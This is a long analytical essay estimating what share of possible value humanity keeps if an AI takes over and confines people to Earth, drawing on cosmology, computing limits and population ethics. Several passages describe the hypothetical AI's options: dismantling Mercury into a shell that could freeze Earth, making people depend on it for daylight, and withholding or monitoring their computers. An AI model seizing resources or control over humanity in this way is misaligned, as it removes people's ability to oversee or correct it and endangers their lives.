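The Sun gets about 10% brighter every billion years. In roughly a billion years, Earth will probably be too hot to keep its oceans, and complex life may disappear sooner. The Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core in about 5 billion years and then swell into a red giant, which will scorch Earth or swallow it.

Settlements elsewhere could last much longer. Ord notes that the smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years and that new stars will keep forming for somewhere between 1 and 100 trillion years. Most settlements would also start late, because even ships travelling at the speed of light would take 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to get to 99% of them. Without intervention, Earth would become uninhabitable before settlers reached most of these galaxies.

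Including time makes Earth's share of starlight smaller, but by far less than a factor of thousands, because long-lived stars are dim. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.001% of the total mass as light. That is at most about 20 billion years' worth at the present rate. A billion years of sunlight on Earth is therefore around 2 × 10^-31 of the starlight still to come, whereas Earth receives 5 × 10^-30 of the power of starlight today. Earth's share of the starlight that could actually be collected would be somewhat higher, since many stars will burn out before anyone reaches them.

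Starlight is not the only source of energy, though. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. If a civilisation could do this with all the ordinary matter in the affectable universe, it would get about a thousand times as much energy as the stars will ever radiate, and Earth's billion years of sunlight would be only 2 × 10^-34 of the total. (Waiting for the universe to cool might also allow more computation per unit of energy.)

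The AI could keep Earth habitable for much longer, if it wanted to. As the Sun brightened, a sunshade could block the excess light. The AI could also remove mass from the Sun, which would make it burn its fuel more slowly. A star with half the Sun's mass lasts roughly ten times as long. Removing half the Sun's mass would take at least as much energy as the Sun emits in about 15 million years, but the AI might do it anyway to keep the material as fuel. The lighter Sun would give only a few percent as much light, so the AI would have to move Earth closer or use mirrors to make up the difference.

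Replacing the Sun might be simpler. At the fusion efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, lighting Earth at its present level for a trillion years would use fuel with about a quarter of the Moon's mass. This would give people on Earth a thousand times as much energy over the planet's lifetime and raise their share by the same factor. The fuel would be a very small loss to an AI that had already agreed to preserve humanity.

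The AI could also end life on Earth very quickly by building solar collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to take Mercury apart and turn half of it into mirrors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which power the mining of material for more collectors, so collection and mining grow exponentially. Under this plan, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

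The mirrors would form a shell at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, inside Earth's orbit. Earth's sunlight would stay almost normal for more than two decades and then fail within a few years. The land would freeze within months of losing sunlight, though the oceans would take far longer to freeze through.

A gap in the shell would prevent this. Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, which is the fraction Yudkowsky used, but the gap would have to be larger because the Sun is a disc in Earth's sky rather than a point. To keep the whole disc visible, the AI would have to leave out about one part in 70,000 of the shell and move the gap as Earth orbits the Sun. To avoid steering the collectors, it could leave a permanent empty belt along the plane of Earth's orbit, about 0.7% of the shell. It might instead complete the shell and light Earth with mirrors or lamps.

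Even the belt would take only 0.7% of the output of one of some 10^21 stars. But the AI would have to keep the gap clear for as long as people lived on Earth, because broken collectors might drift into it. People would depend on the AI for daylight and could die if it stopped clearing the gap, whether from hostility or loss of interest.

### Other civilisations

Ord's limits describe what humanity could reach in an otherwise empty universe. If other civilisations are also expanding, they would take some of those galaxies whether or not an AI took over here. The best feasible future would be smaller, so Earth would make up a larger share of it. A civilisation up to 33 billion light years away, twice the radius of the affectable universe, could set out now and compete for some of the same galaxies.

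Nobody knows how common such civilisations are, but none seems to have reached us, which is some evidence. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards to see how many galaxies could have sent probes here by now. At 99% of the speed of light, probes could have come from any of 1.89 million galaxies if they set out a billion years ago, or 388 million if they set out 5 billion years ago. Other civilisations would have had plenty of time to send them, since about three quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could host complex life are older than the Sun.

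This allows a rough estimate of how much rivals could take. Suppose expanding civilisations have been possible for 5 billion years and would settle every galaxy they could. If they were much more common than one per 388 million galaxies, at least one would probably have reached us by now. At that density, each would have a few hundred million galaxies to itself, about a tenth of the 4.13 billion that a probe from Earth could reach at the same speed. If such civilisations have been possible for only a billion years, each one's share could be as little as a two-thousandth. Rivals might therefore reduce the reachable total enough to raise Earth's share of it by one to three orders of magnitude.

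The main weakness of this estimate is a selection effect. Humans could only have evolved in a place that no expanding civilisation had already taken. We would find our surroundings empty even if such civilisations were filling most of the universe, so we may learn little from that emptiness about how common rivals are.

Other civilisations could also be expanding towards us even though we see none. Ord notes that we can't see a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light until it has come halfway to us, and we would see one expanding at nearly the speed of light only shortly before it arrived. In the most crowded case, humanity might have got little more than the Milky Way, and Earth's share would rise by nine orders of magnitude to 5 × 10^-21.

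### If dark energy is changing

Ord's calculation also assumes that dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe its behaviour with a number called w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and a constant density means w = −1. The future depends on where w ends up:

- Between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating, and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach. If w stayed at −0.86, for example, the reachable volume would be about twice as large as Ord's.
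- Above −1/3, expansion stops accelerating. Given enough time, a ship could reach any galaxy, however distant.
- Below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and time may end at a definite date.

Evidence that dark energy might be weakening comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which DESI uses as a ruler to measure how fast space was expanding at different times. In March 2025, DESI's researchers combined three years of data with measurements of supernovae (exploding stars) and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that the combined data favor changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending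 on which supernova collection is used, which is below the five that physicists usually require before announcing a discovery.

Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Supernovae Unite* that better calibration of one supernova collection has since lowered the highest of these figures from 4.2 to about 3.2. They then merged that collection with another, for a total of 2,884 supernovae, and found a preference of 3.3 for changing dark energy. But a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable parameters, gave it only weak support.

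The best fit has w = −0.86 today, rising as space expands. If the formula held, w would reach −0.26 by the time the universe had doubled in size, and the expansion would already have stopped accelerating. But the formula is only a convenient way to describe past expansion, and there is little reason to trust it that far ahead.

Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, finds no compelling case that dark energy is changing. Using DESI's distances and the merged supernova collection, he gets a preference for changing dark energy of only 1.6 standard deviations. With the recalibrated smaller collection, the preference is 2.0, and it drops to 0.25 when he leaves out the nearest supernovae, which came from other surveys. An error of about 1% in matching the brightness of near and distant supernovae could therefore look like changing dark energy.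 He thinks small errors in the microwave background data could also explain why those data imply slightly more matter than DESI's do.

Cosmologists now disagree partly about whether the evidence for changing dark energy holds up without supernova data. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, agrees that nearby supernovae produced most of the signal in DESI's first-year data, but argues that the three-year data favour changing dark energy even when combined only with the microwave background. Efstathiou puts that preference at a mild 2 to 3 standard deviations. Other cosmologists are much more confident. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by the result.

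In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further and suggested that expansion is not accelerating even now. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, and Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) both report that this was mistaken.

Gialamas also looks at where changing dark energy might lead, using a model in which dark energy comes from a field that stayed almost still for most of cosmic history and has recently begun to roll downhill. In 93.8% of the solutions, weighted by probability, the field ends up with negative energy, and the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. This figure depends on the chosen model and its assumptions, so it isn't the overall chance that the universe will collapse, and it doesn't indicate when a collapse would begin. The single best-fitting solution doesn't lead to collapse,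 and the model needs the field to start extraordinarily close to the top of its hill, for no known reason.

A collapse of the universe would reduce what humanity could have reached, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Even if the universe ended in a billion years, light could travel nearly a billion light years before then. A region of that radius is about 1/4,500 of the affectable universe, so Earth's share would rise by a factor of less than 10,000. If the universe lasted tens of billions of years, ships could still reach a large share of the galaxies, and the main loss would be the long era of dim stars afterwards.

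If acceleration merely fades, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a ship could reach, and Earth's share of them could be arbitrarily small. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) mentions a theoretical reason to take fading seriously, which is that permanent acceleration conflicts with string theory.

Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources in practice. Ships would take so long to reach the most distant galaxies that most of the matter there might have decayed. Humanity would also eventually meet other civilisations, however rare they are, and each would probably end up with a finite region. The size of the best feasible future would then depend on how far away those civilisations are, which nobody knows.

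## How many minds Earth could support

Bostrom's estimates of how many people could ever live range from 10^16 biological people on Earth to 10^58 digital minds in the reachable universe. Comparing these numbers directly exaggerates what humanity loses by keeping only Earth, because people on Earth could also build computers to run digital minds.

### Bostrom's totals

The number for Earth comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support a billion people. If each life lasts a century, that makes 10^16 lives. EA Forum's *Universe's resources* describes this as the total for a population close to today's, but Bostrom assumes only about an eighth as many people. Eight billion people would bring the total to 8 × 10^16 lives.

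Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, notes that almost all estimates of how many people Earth can support are above a billion. Published estimates run from two billion to thousands of billions, and Newberry uses 11 billion, the UN's projection for 2100. The total is only about 10^14 lives because Newberry cautiously assumes that humanity lasts a million years, roughly its expected lifespan if it faced only natural risks. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, so a billion years seems a fair assumption under custody.

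The two totals for the universe come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). For biological people, he starts with about 10^20 reachable stars and assumes that a tenth of them have a planet that people could live on, perhaps after some engineering. Each planet holds a billion people for a billion years, as in the estimate for Earth, which gives 10^35 lives.

For digital minds, Nick Bostrom imagines surrounding the stars with solar collectors that power computers close to the physical limit of efficiency. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, puts the total at 10^85 operations or more, enough for at least 10^58 lives. That allows 10^27 operations per life, or about 3 × 10^17 per second for a hundred years.

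Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a lower digital total of 10^52 lives, but it seems to contain a mistake. It equates 10^71 operations with 10^54 years of experience, which gives each mind 10^17 operations per year. His 2003 estimate for a human brain was 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, 10^71 operations would run a mind for 10^54 seconds, or about 3 × 10^44 lives.

### What Earth's sunlight could run

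To estimate how many digital minds Earth could support at once, we can multiply the available power by the number of operations a computer performs per joule, then divide by the number of operations per second a mind needs.

Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the peak efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026, at about 2.5 × 10^13 very low-precision operations per joule. Real workloads also spend energy on moving data and cooling, so Sharma uses 10^12 operations per joule as a realistic figure for current hardware.

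How much computation a mind needs is much less certain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating this. They include counting the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from artificial systems that already do the work of one part of the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software.

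With these numbers, all of Earth's sunlight would power 2 × 10^29 operations per second on current hardware, enough for 200 trillion minds, or about 25,000 times the present human population.

| Efficiency | Minds on all of Earth's sunlight | Minds on 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current hardware, realistic use | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Rubin chip at its peak | 5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| As efficient as a human brain (20 watts) | 10^16 | 10^14 |
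| Landauer's limit at 300 K, one bit erased per operation | 7 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^20 |

The table leaves out losses in collecting sunlight, which would lower the figure in every row by the same factor. Each Rubin chip uses around 2 kilowatts, so using all the sunlight would take about 10^14 chips, or one for every five square metres of Earth's surface, including the oceans.

Earth could support far more digital minds than people because keeping a person alive takes much more energy than running a brain. Earth receives about 25 million watts of sunlight for each person now living, and a brain uses 20. The rest warms the air and oceans, drives the weather and feeds plants, most of which people don't eat. Current chips are about 50 times less efficient than brains on these assumptions, but they don't need a planet's worth of sunlight to keep running.

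The number of minds depends heavily on how much computation a brain requires. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible, which would put the total on current hardware between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^12 minds. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching a brain's abilities requires more than 10^21. At 10^21, current hardware running on all of Earth's sunlight could support only 200 million minds, far fewer than the number of people alive today.

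Memory and the speed of moving data between processors may limit the number of minds Earth could support more than processing speed does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) finds that these are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

Landauer's limit, in the last row of the table, is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

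*E = k × T × ln 2*

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. That is 350 million times the number of operations current hardware performs per joule. But an arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If each operation erased a thousand bits, Earth could support 7 × 10^19 minds rather than 7 × 10^22.

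The limit applies only to erasing information, and computers can avoid much of that. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) explains that a computer can store all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state. In principle, this takes energy only to prepare the inputs and record the answer. A real machine would also have to erase bits to correct its errors. Nobody knows how many erasures an efficient mind would need, so 7 × 10^22 is better read as an illustration than as a maximum.

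### Waste heat and the biosphere

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate away. The temperature of a sphere that radiates power P from a surface of radius r is roughly

*T = [P / (4πσr²)]^(1/4)*

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. An airless Earth that used all its sunlight for computing would settle at about 280 K, which is comfortable for electronics. If the AI sent four times as much power, the surface would reach about 395 K (122°C). With a hundred times as much, it would reach about 880 K, hot enough to melt lead.

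Hotter computers also use more energy for each erasure. Sandberg and his co-authors show that the number of erasures per second grows only as P^(3/4), where P is the power supplied, so a hundred times the power would give about 32 times the computation. To compute much more, people would need radiators in space, which the AI might not count as part of their allotment.

If Earth must remain a home for biological people and wildlife, the limit is much tighter. Extra heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight would warm the planet by 0.7°C, which may already be as much as people would accept. Computers that run on sunlight already reaching the ground add less heat, but their solar panels take light from plants and absorb some that would otherwise be reflected.

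Newberry estimates that Earth could support about 140 trillion digital people, assuming that they could have 1% of Earth's sunlight and that each would use about as much power as a human brain. (Newberry gives that power as 20 watts but uses 12 in the calculation. At 20 watts, the total would be about 85 trillion.) On current hardware, the same share of sunlight would support two trillion minds, still about 250 times the present human population.

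Keeping the biosphere therefore reduces the number of digital minds by a factor of about 100. The AI could shrink this loss by using infrared light, which makes up about half of sunlight. Plants don't use infrared for photosynthesis, but it helps keep the planet warm. In principle, a filter in space could collect it and send its energy to computers on Earth, whose waste heat would replace the missing warmth. It is unclear how wildlife and the weather would respond.

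### Waiting for a colder universe

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so the same fuel should allow more computation in a colder universe. The cosmic microwave background is now at about 3 K and will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor of around 3 × 10^-30 K set by the accelerating expansion. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its resources and then aestivate (lie dormant through the warm period). Waiting might give it 10^30 times as much computation per joule.

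Waiting might seem to make up for having only Earth. By one estimate, Earth's mass, converted to energy in the distant future, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe now, so many civilisations might be content to stay at home and wait.

The full gain of 10^30 is out of reach for practical reasons, some of which the paper acknowledges. Below about 10^-8 K, quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of errors. The universe will cool to that temperature in around 270 billion years, and stopping there would reduce the gain to about 3 × 10^8.

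A small allotment also has little surface from which to radiate heat, which limits how cold it can stay. Suppose people could convert all of Earth's mass into energy and had 10^34 years to use it, after which protons might decay and destroy their computers. They could use about 1.7 watts over that time. By the formula above, an Earth-sized sphere radiating 1.7 watts would stay at about 0.016 K, even if its surroundings became colder. That is less than 200 times colder than today's background radiation, so the gain from waiting would be less than 200-fold. A larger and thinner radiator would stay colder.

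Even so, 1.7 watts at that temperature would power about 10^25 erasures per second. If each operation takes one erasure and each mind needs 10^15 operations per second, that could support 10 billion minds for 10^34 years.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait. The resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system is more ordered than it would be in equilibrium. A computer can use one bit of negentropy to erase one bit of information at any temperature.

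An engine running on the heat that flows from a hot block to a cold block can power erasures, and the cold block can absorb the resulting disorder, until both blocks reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends on how far from equilibrium the blocks were at the start, not on the temperature of outer space. The universe is still full of hot and cold things that could absorb the disorder, but the original argument assumes that all of it has to go into the background radiation.

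Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would help a civilisation that controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up all the differences within it. The matter would then be warmer than the still-cooling background, by a margin that grew with time. This seems right as thermodynamics, though they warn that their model leaves out features of the real expanding universe.

People under custody would reach this point much sooner than a civilisation free to spread, because they could never get more matter than their allotment. They would lose nothing by starting to use their stock of negentropy early, but they should still compute slowly, because faster operations waste more energy. After the stock ran out, they could wait for space to cool and get some more computation from the leftover heat, as long as the AI didn't heat their surroundings in the meantime.

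A small amount of matter could supply much more energy than Earth's sunlight. Earth receives about 6 × 10^33 joules of sunlight over a billion years. If people could convert matter entirely into energy, they would get the same amount from an asteroid about 40 kilometres across. The AI could store that matter almost indefinitely.

### Earth's share of the minds

Better computers and longer waits increase the number of minds Earth could support by many orders of magnitude. They do the same for every other place that uses them. Earth's share of all possible minds is

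*share = (Earth's resources × minds per unit on Earth) / (reachable resources × minds per unit elsewhere)*

If people would have used the galaxies as efficiently as they use Earth, each unit of resources would support the same number of minds in both places, so Earth's share of the minds would equal its share of the resources. Sandberg and his co-authors get a higher share for Earth only because they assume that Earth's resources are saved for later while the rest of the universe's are used right away. If humanity had the galaxies, it could have saved their resources too.

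Newberry estimates that Earth could support about 10^14 digital people at once and the affectable universe about 10^44. Earth's share is therefore about one part in 10^30, close to its share of the starlight.

The biological totals should give about the same share, because Newberry scales them by starlight too. But the totals are 10^10 people for Earth and 10^35 for the affectable universe, which makes Earth's share one part in 10^25. This seems to be an arithmetic error. Newberry multiplies 2 × 10^19 people per star by at least 10^11 stars and gets 10^25 for the Milky Way, but the product is 2 × 10^30. Correcting this raises the total for the affectable universe to about 10^40 and lowers Earth's share to the expected one part in 10^30.

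Earth's share changes a great deal if people elsewhere would have lived differently from people on Earth. We can compare the cases using Bostrom's totals and applying his assumptions about digital minds to Earth. A billion years of sunlight on Earth could power about 2 × 10^54 operations at Landauer's limit, which is enough for 2 × 10^27 lives at 10^27 operations per life.

| | Biological universe (10^35 lives) | Digital universe (10^58 lives) |
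|---|---|---|
| Biological Earth (10^16 lives) | 10^-19 | 10^-42 |
| Digital Earth (2 × 10^27 lives) | 2 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-31 |

If all minds were digital, Earth could support 2 × 10^-31 of the lives that the whole universe could, the same as its share of the starlight still to come. Keeping a biosphere on Earth would lower that fraction to about 2 × 10^-33, because only Earth would have to give up most of its sunlight.

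A biological Earth's share of a biological universe is much larger, at 10^-19, because Bostrom's biological settlers live only on planets. They leave nine stars in ten empty and let nearly all the light of the others escape into space. Bostrom notes that they could increase their numbers by many orders of magnitude by building rotating habitats in space. If they built enough of these to use starlight as fully as Earth does, a biological Earth's share would also fall to around 10^-31.

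The largest share, 2 × 10^-8, requires people to create digital minds on Earth when they would have settled the galaxies only with biological ones. This is hard to reconcile with the best feasible future, in which people would presumably have created digital minds elsewhere too if they were worth creating on Earth.

The smallest share, 10^-42, is easier to imagine. It assumes that digital minds would have filled the galaxies, but that people on Earth remain biological, either by choice or because the AI won't let them build the computers needed for this. Earth then has about 10^11 times fewer lives than it could have had with digital minds, and humanity also loses the galaxies.

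### Whether digital minds can have good lives

All the digital totals assume that digital minds can have lives of value. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), such minds remain largely hypothetical. Current AI systems might matter morally, but only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet the theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. Carlsmith's estimate concerns how well a computer performs tasks, so it can't show whether the computer feels anything.

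A copy of a human brain may have to be very detailed, even if copying seems safer than designing a new kind of mind. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain an emulation has to include. If it needs individual molecules as well as neurons, the number of minds per joule could be far lower than calculated above.

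It is also unclear how to count digital minds. In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of chips generates the conversation of a hundred virtual friends. Shiller's forecasts would include this as a hundred minds, one for each relationship, while an estimate based on operations would be the same however many friends there were. Near-duplicate minds may also add less value than different ones, as a later section discusses.

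Digital minds might instead be worth more than the totals suggest. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If people could create such beings, a count of human-like minds would greatly understate what Earth could achieve. It would understate by the same factor what the galaxies could have achieved.

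Doubts about digital minds therefore do little to raise Earth's share. If digital minds can't have lives of value, they add nothing on Earth or anywhere else, so only biological people count. Earth's share is then between about 10^-31 and 10^-19, depending on how fully space settlers would have used the starlight.

### Whether the AI would allow the computers

Even if digital minds can live well, people can create them only if the AI lets them build and run the computers. Sharma makes a related point about today's economy: we can't work out who will get to use computing power by calculating how much of it a given amount of energy could support.

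An AI might have good reason not to let humans have computers powerful enough to run trillions of minds. Those computers could also run a rival AI, and a large population of fast digital minds might be harder to control than biological humans. An AI that spares humans only because it dislikes killing them, like the commenter's hypothetical AI in the first section, would have no reason to take that risk.

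On the other hand, allowing the computers would use almost none of the AI's resources, because they could run on sunlight it had already left to Earth. The AI could also run the minds on its own machines, where it could watch what they did. People would then depend on the AI to keep those minds running, and it could pause, copy or alter them at any time.

A very small concession would change the number of minds on Earth. A billionth of Earth's sunlight is 200 megawatts, about the power of one large data centre. On current hardware, this would support about 200,000 minds. At Landauer's limit, with one bit erased per operation, it would support 70 trillion, nearly 10,000 times Earth's current human population.

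## The share when value grows in proportion to resources

If value is proportional to resources, humanity keeps about 5 × 10^-30 of the value it could have achieved, which is Earth's share of the starlight in the affectable universe. If humanity kept the whole solar system, the share would be about 10^-20.

A moral theory is resource-linear if twice the resources, used equally well, allow twice the value. The main example is the total view in population ethics, which holds that an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in all the lives it contains. If one star can support a trillion good lives, two such stars can support two trillion, and the second trillion adds as much value as the first.

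Critical-level views are also linear. On these views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing is above some fixed level:

*value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + (w₃ − c) + …*

Here each w is the wellbeing in one life and c is the critical level. Setting c to zero gives the total view. A higher c leaves the proportionality intact but could make Earth's value negative. If c is 50, a life at 60 adds 10 and a life at 40 subtracts 10, even if the person living it is glad to be alive. Custody could then be worse than extinction merely because people on Earth had decent but unremarkable lives.

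In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out that giving priority to the badly off, or counting equality as a further good, doesn't automatically put an upper limit on value.

Value only has to grow roughly in proportion to resources, and only at large scales. A civilisation with a hundred stars might achieve more than a hundred times as much as one with a single star, because it can specialise and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these gains eventually level out, since large enough regions of the universe are much the same.

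### Why each region counts separately

Linear theories are separable in resources. This means that we can divide the universe into large regions, value each one on its own, and add up the results:

*V(universe) = V(region 1) + V(region 2) + …*

Under separability, the value a region contributes doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere. If each of 20 billion similar galaxies can contribute at most v, together they can contribute at most 20 billion times v, so separability implies linearity. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that only linear theories are separable.

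It follows that there is some best way to use a given amount of matter and energy, and that the best possible universe contains as many copies of it as resources allow, each worth as much as the first. Each copy could be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a moment of simple bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Anyone who thinks a billion near-identical civilisations are worth much less than a billion different ones rejects separability, because they think the value of each civilisation depends on what the others are like.

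### Calculating the kept share

On a linear theory, the value of any future is the amount of resources people use multiplied by the value they get per unit. The kept share is therefore a product of two ratios:

*kept share = (allotment ÷ resources used in the best feasible future) × (value efficiency of the allotment ÷ value efficiency of the best feasible future)*

If people would get as much value from each unit of their allotment as from each unit of the galaxies, the second ratio is 1 and the share of value they keep equals their share of resources. The last column below shows how much more value per unit they would have to get from their allotment than from the galaxies to keep 1% of the total.

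| Allotment | Kept share, used equally well | Used a tenth as well | Advantage needed to keep 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5 × 10^-30 | 5 × 10^-31 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Solar system | 10^-20 | 10^-21 | 10^18 |
| Milky Way, by power | 10^-9 | 10^-10 | 10^7 |
| Milky Way, by number of galaxies | 5 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^-12 | 2 × 10^8 |

The bottom row shows Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of one 20-billionth for an ideal society spread across our galaxy. They assume that nobody uses the remaining galaxies for extremely good ends.

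Earth's 5 × 10^-30 is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 97 times in a row.

People on Earth can't close a gap this large by using the planet better. Suppose they replaced today's population with about 10^13 times as many digital minds (7 × 10^22, the earlier illustrative figure for computers at Landauer's limit). Suppose also that each lived in the state that Dostoevsky said he experienced during his epileptic seizures, a few seconds of which he thought worth ten years of life. Taken literally, his claim makes each moment about 60 million times better than an ordinary one, though Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that he was exaggerating. Even if the galaxies held only ordinary people, as densely as Earth does now, Earth would have only about three billionths of the value.

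In the best feasible future, the galaxies would get both improvements too. The second ratio can be far above 1 only if something on Earth can't be reproduced elsewhere, such as the original biosphere or the places where human history happened. For Earth to keep even 1% of the total value, these irreplaceable things would have to be worth more than the flourishing lives on 10^27 Earths. Value would then hardly be proportional to resources.

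Even with slow ships or crowded neighbours, Earth's share would be no more than about 5 × 10^-21.

### Why value might be linear

The simplest argument for linearity has two steps. First, a life matters as much in a distant galaxy as it does here, because distance makes no difference to the person living it. Second, adding good lives doesn't make the existing ones worth less. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) endorses the second step. A human life is valuable in itself, so one more identical life should be worth the same however many there already are. The hundredth apple, by contrast, is worth less than the first because apples are valued for their use, and a person can only eat so many. Together, the two steps imply that a galaxy of good lives is worth the same wherever it is and however many others like it exist.

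Another argument for separability is that theories without it make the right choice depend on unrelated events. On the view that we should maximise average wellbeing, whether it is good to have a child depends on whether the child would be happier than the average person who ever lives. Prospective parents would therefore need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which is why philosophers call this the Egyptology objection.

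Theories that cap the value of the whole universe have the same problem. If enough wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe may already be close to the cap, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. They are even more sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since an extra year of misery doesn't seem less bad because other years of misery came before it.

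Separability can be doubted, however. Many people would think human extinction a greater loss if humans were the only intelligent life in the universe than if a million other civilisations were flourishing. On a linear theory, the loss is the same in both cases. Someone who cares about there being at least one flourishing civilisation could also think that a happy Earth under custody secures something very important, and that flourishing in more galaxies would only repeat it.

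### A 0.001% chance against a guaranteed utopia

The main objection to linear theories is that they imply that we should take gambles that look terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to the solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. On a linear theory, the utopia is worth at most about 10^-20. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 9 × 10^-6, or about 900 trillion times as much as the utopia.

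The comparison is more extreme for Earth. Suppose an AI offers people all the galaxies if a fair coin lands heads 90 times in a row, but will kill everyone if any flip lands tails. If humanity would use the galaxies as well as possible, the offer is worth about 160 times as much as a billion years of safety and happiness on Earth.

A defender of linearity can reply that judging a gamble to be better doesn't commit anyone to taking it. This makes the theory easier to accept but doesn't fully answer the objection. If a natural event were about to replace the utopia with the gamble, without anyone choosing it, linearity would still imply that we should hope it happens.

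Another possible reply is to count lives linearly but be averse to risk. However, the scale used here defines a future's value through gambles. Someone who is risk-averse enough to consider the solar-system utopia as good as a coin flip for the best feasible future gives the utopia a value of 0.5, so their view is not linear in the relevant sense. They also have to explain why they are much more cautious about the number of good lives than the lives themselves seem to justify.

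### The costs of refusing long shots

Wilkinson accepts that such gambles can be better than a guaranteed good, a position known as fanaticism. He defines it as the view that, for any finite amount of value and any probability above zero, there is some larger amount such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller amount for certain. He finds this counterintuitive too, but thinks rejecting it is worse.

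Beckstead and Thomas, who call the same sort of view "reckless", show why it is hard to avoid. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. This trade seems good, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

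We can respond in three ways. We can accept that the final ticket is better than the first, which is reckless. We can hold that at some point even an enormous gain doesn't justify a slight extra risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. Or we can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before.

This paradox supports a tiny kept share less than it might seem to, because it relies on payoffs far larger than the affectable universe. The affectable universe has about 10^20 times the solar system's power, so 20 tenfold increases are enough to get from one to the other. Someone who starts with a guaranteed utopia around the Sun and makes 20 trades on the devil's terms ends up with a 98% chance of the whole affectable universe. They could accept every trade and still value the utopia almost 98% as much as the whole affectable universe. To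 get the probability down to 0.001% in 20 trades, the devil would have to cut it by about 44% each time, and refusing such trades isn't timid.

The stronger arguments against timidity again concern distant events. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a small chance that a remote galaxy contains n people, whom we can't affect. We have two options:

- We can create n people here, but only in an even less likely case in which the remote galaxy is empty.
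- We can create a trillion times as many people here, with a probability more than a trillion times greater, but only if the remote galaxy is inhabited.

The second option seems far better, but any timid theory implies that it is no better in at least one case like this, because the option's benefits come only when many people already exist.

Timid theories also require strange caution. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life are already close to the ceiling on value, and we can choose between two deals that each depend on a coin toss. Deal A gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Deal B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a timid theory, Deal A is better, because the extra second of misery counts for more than the extra happy years.

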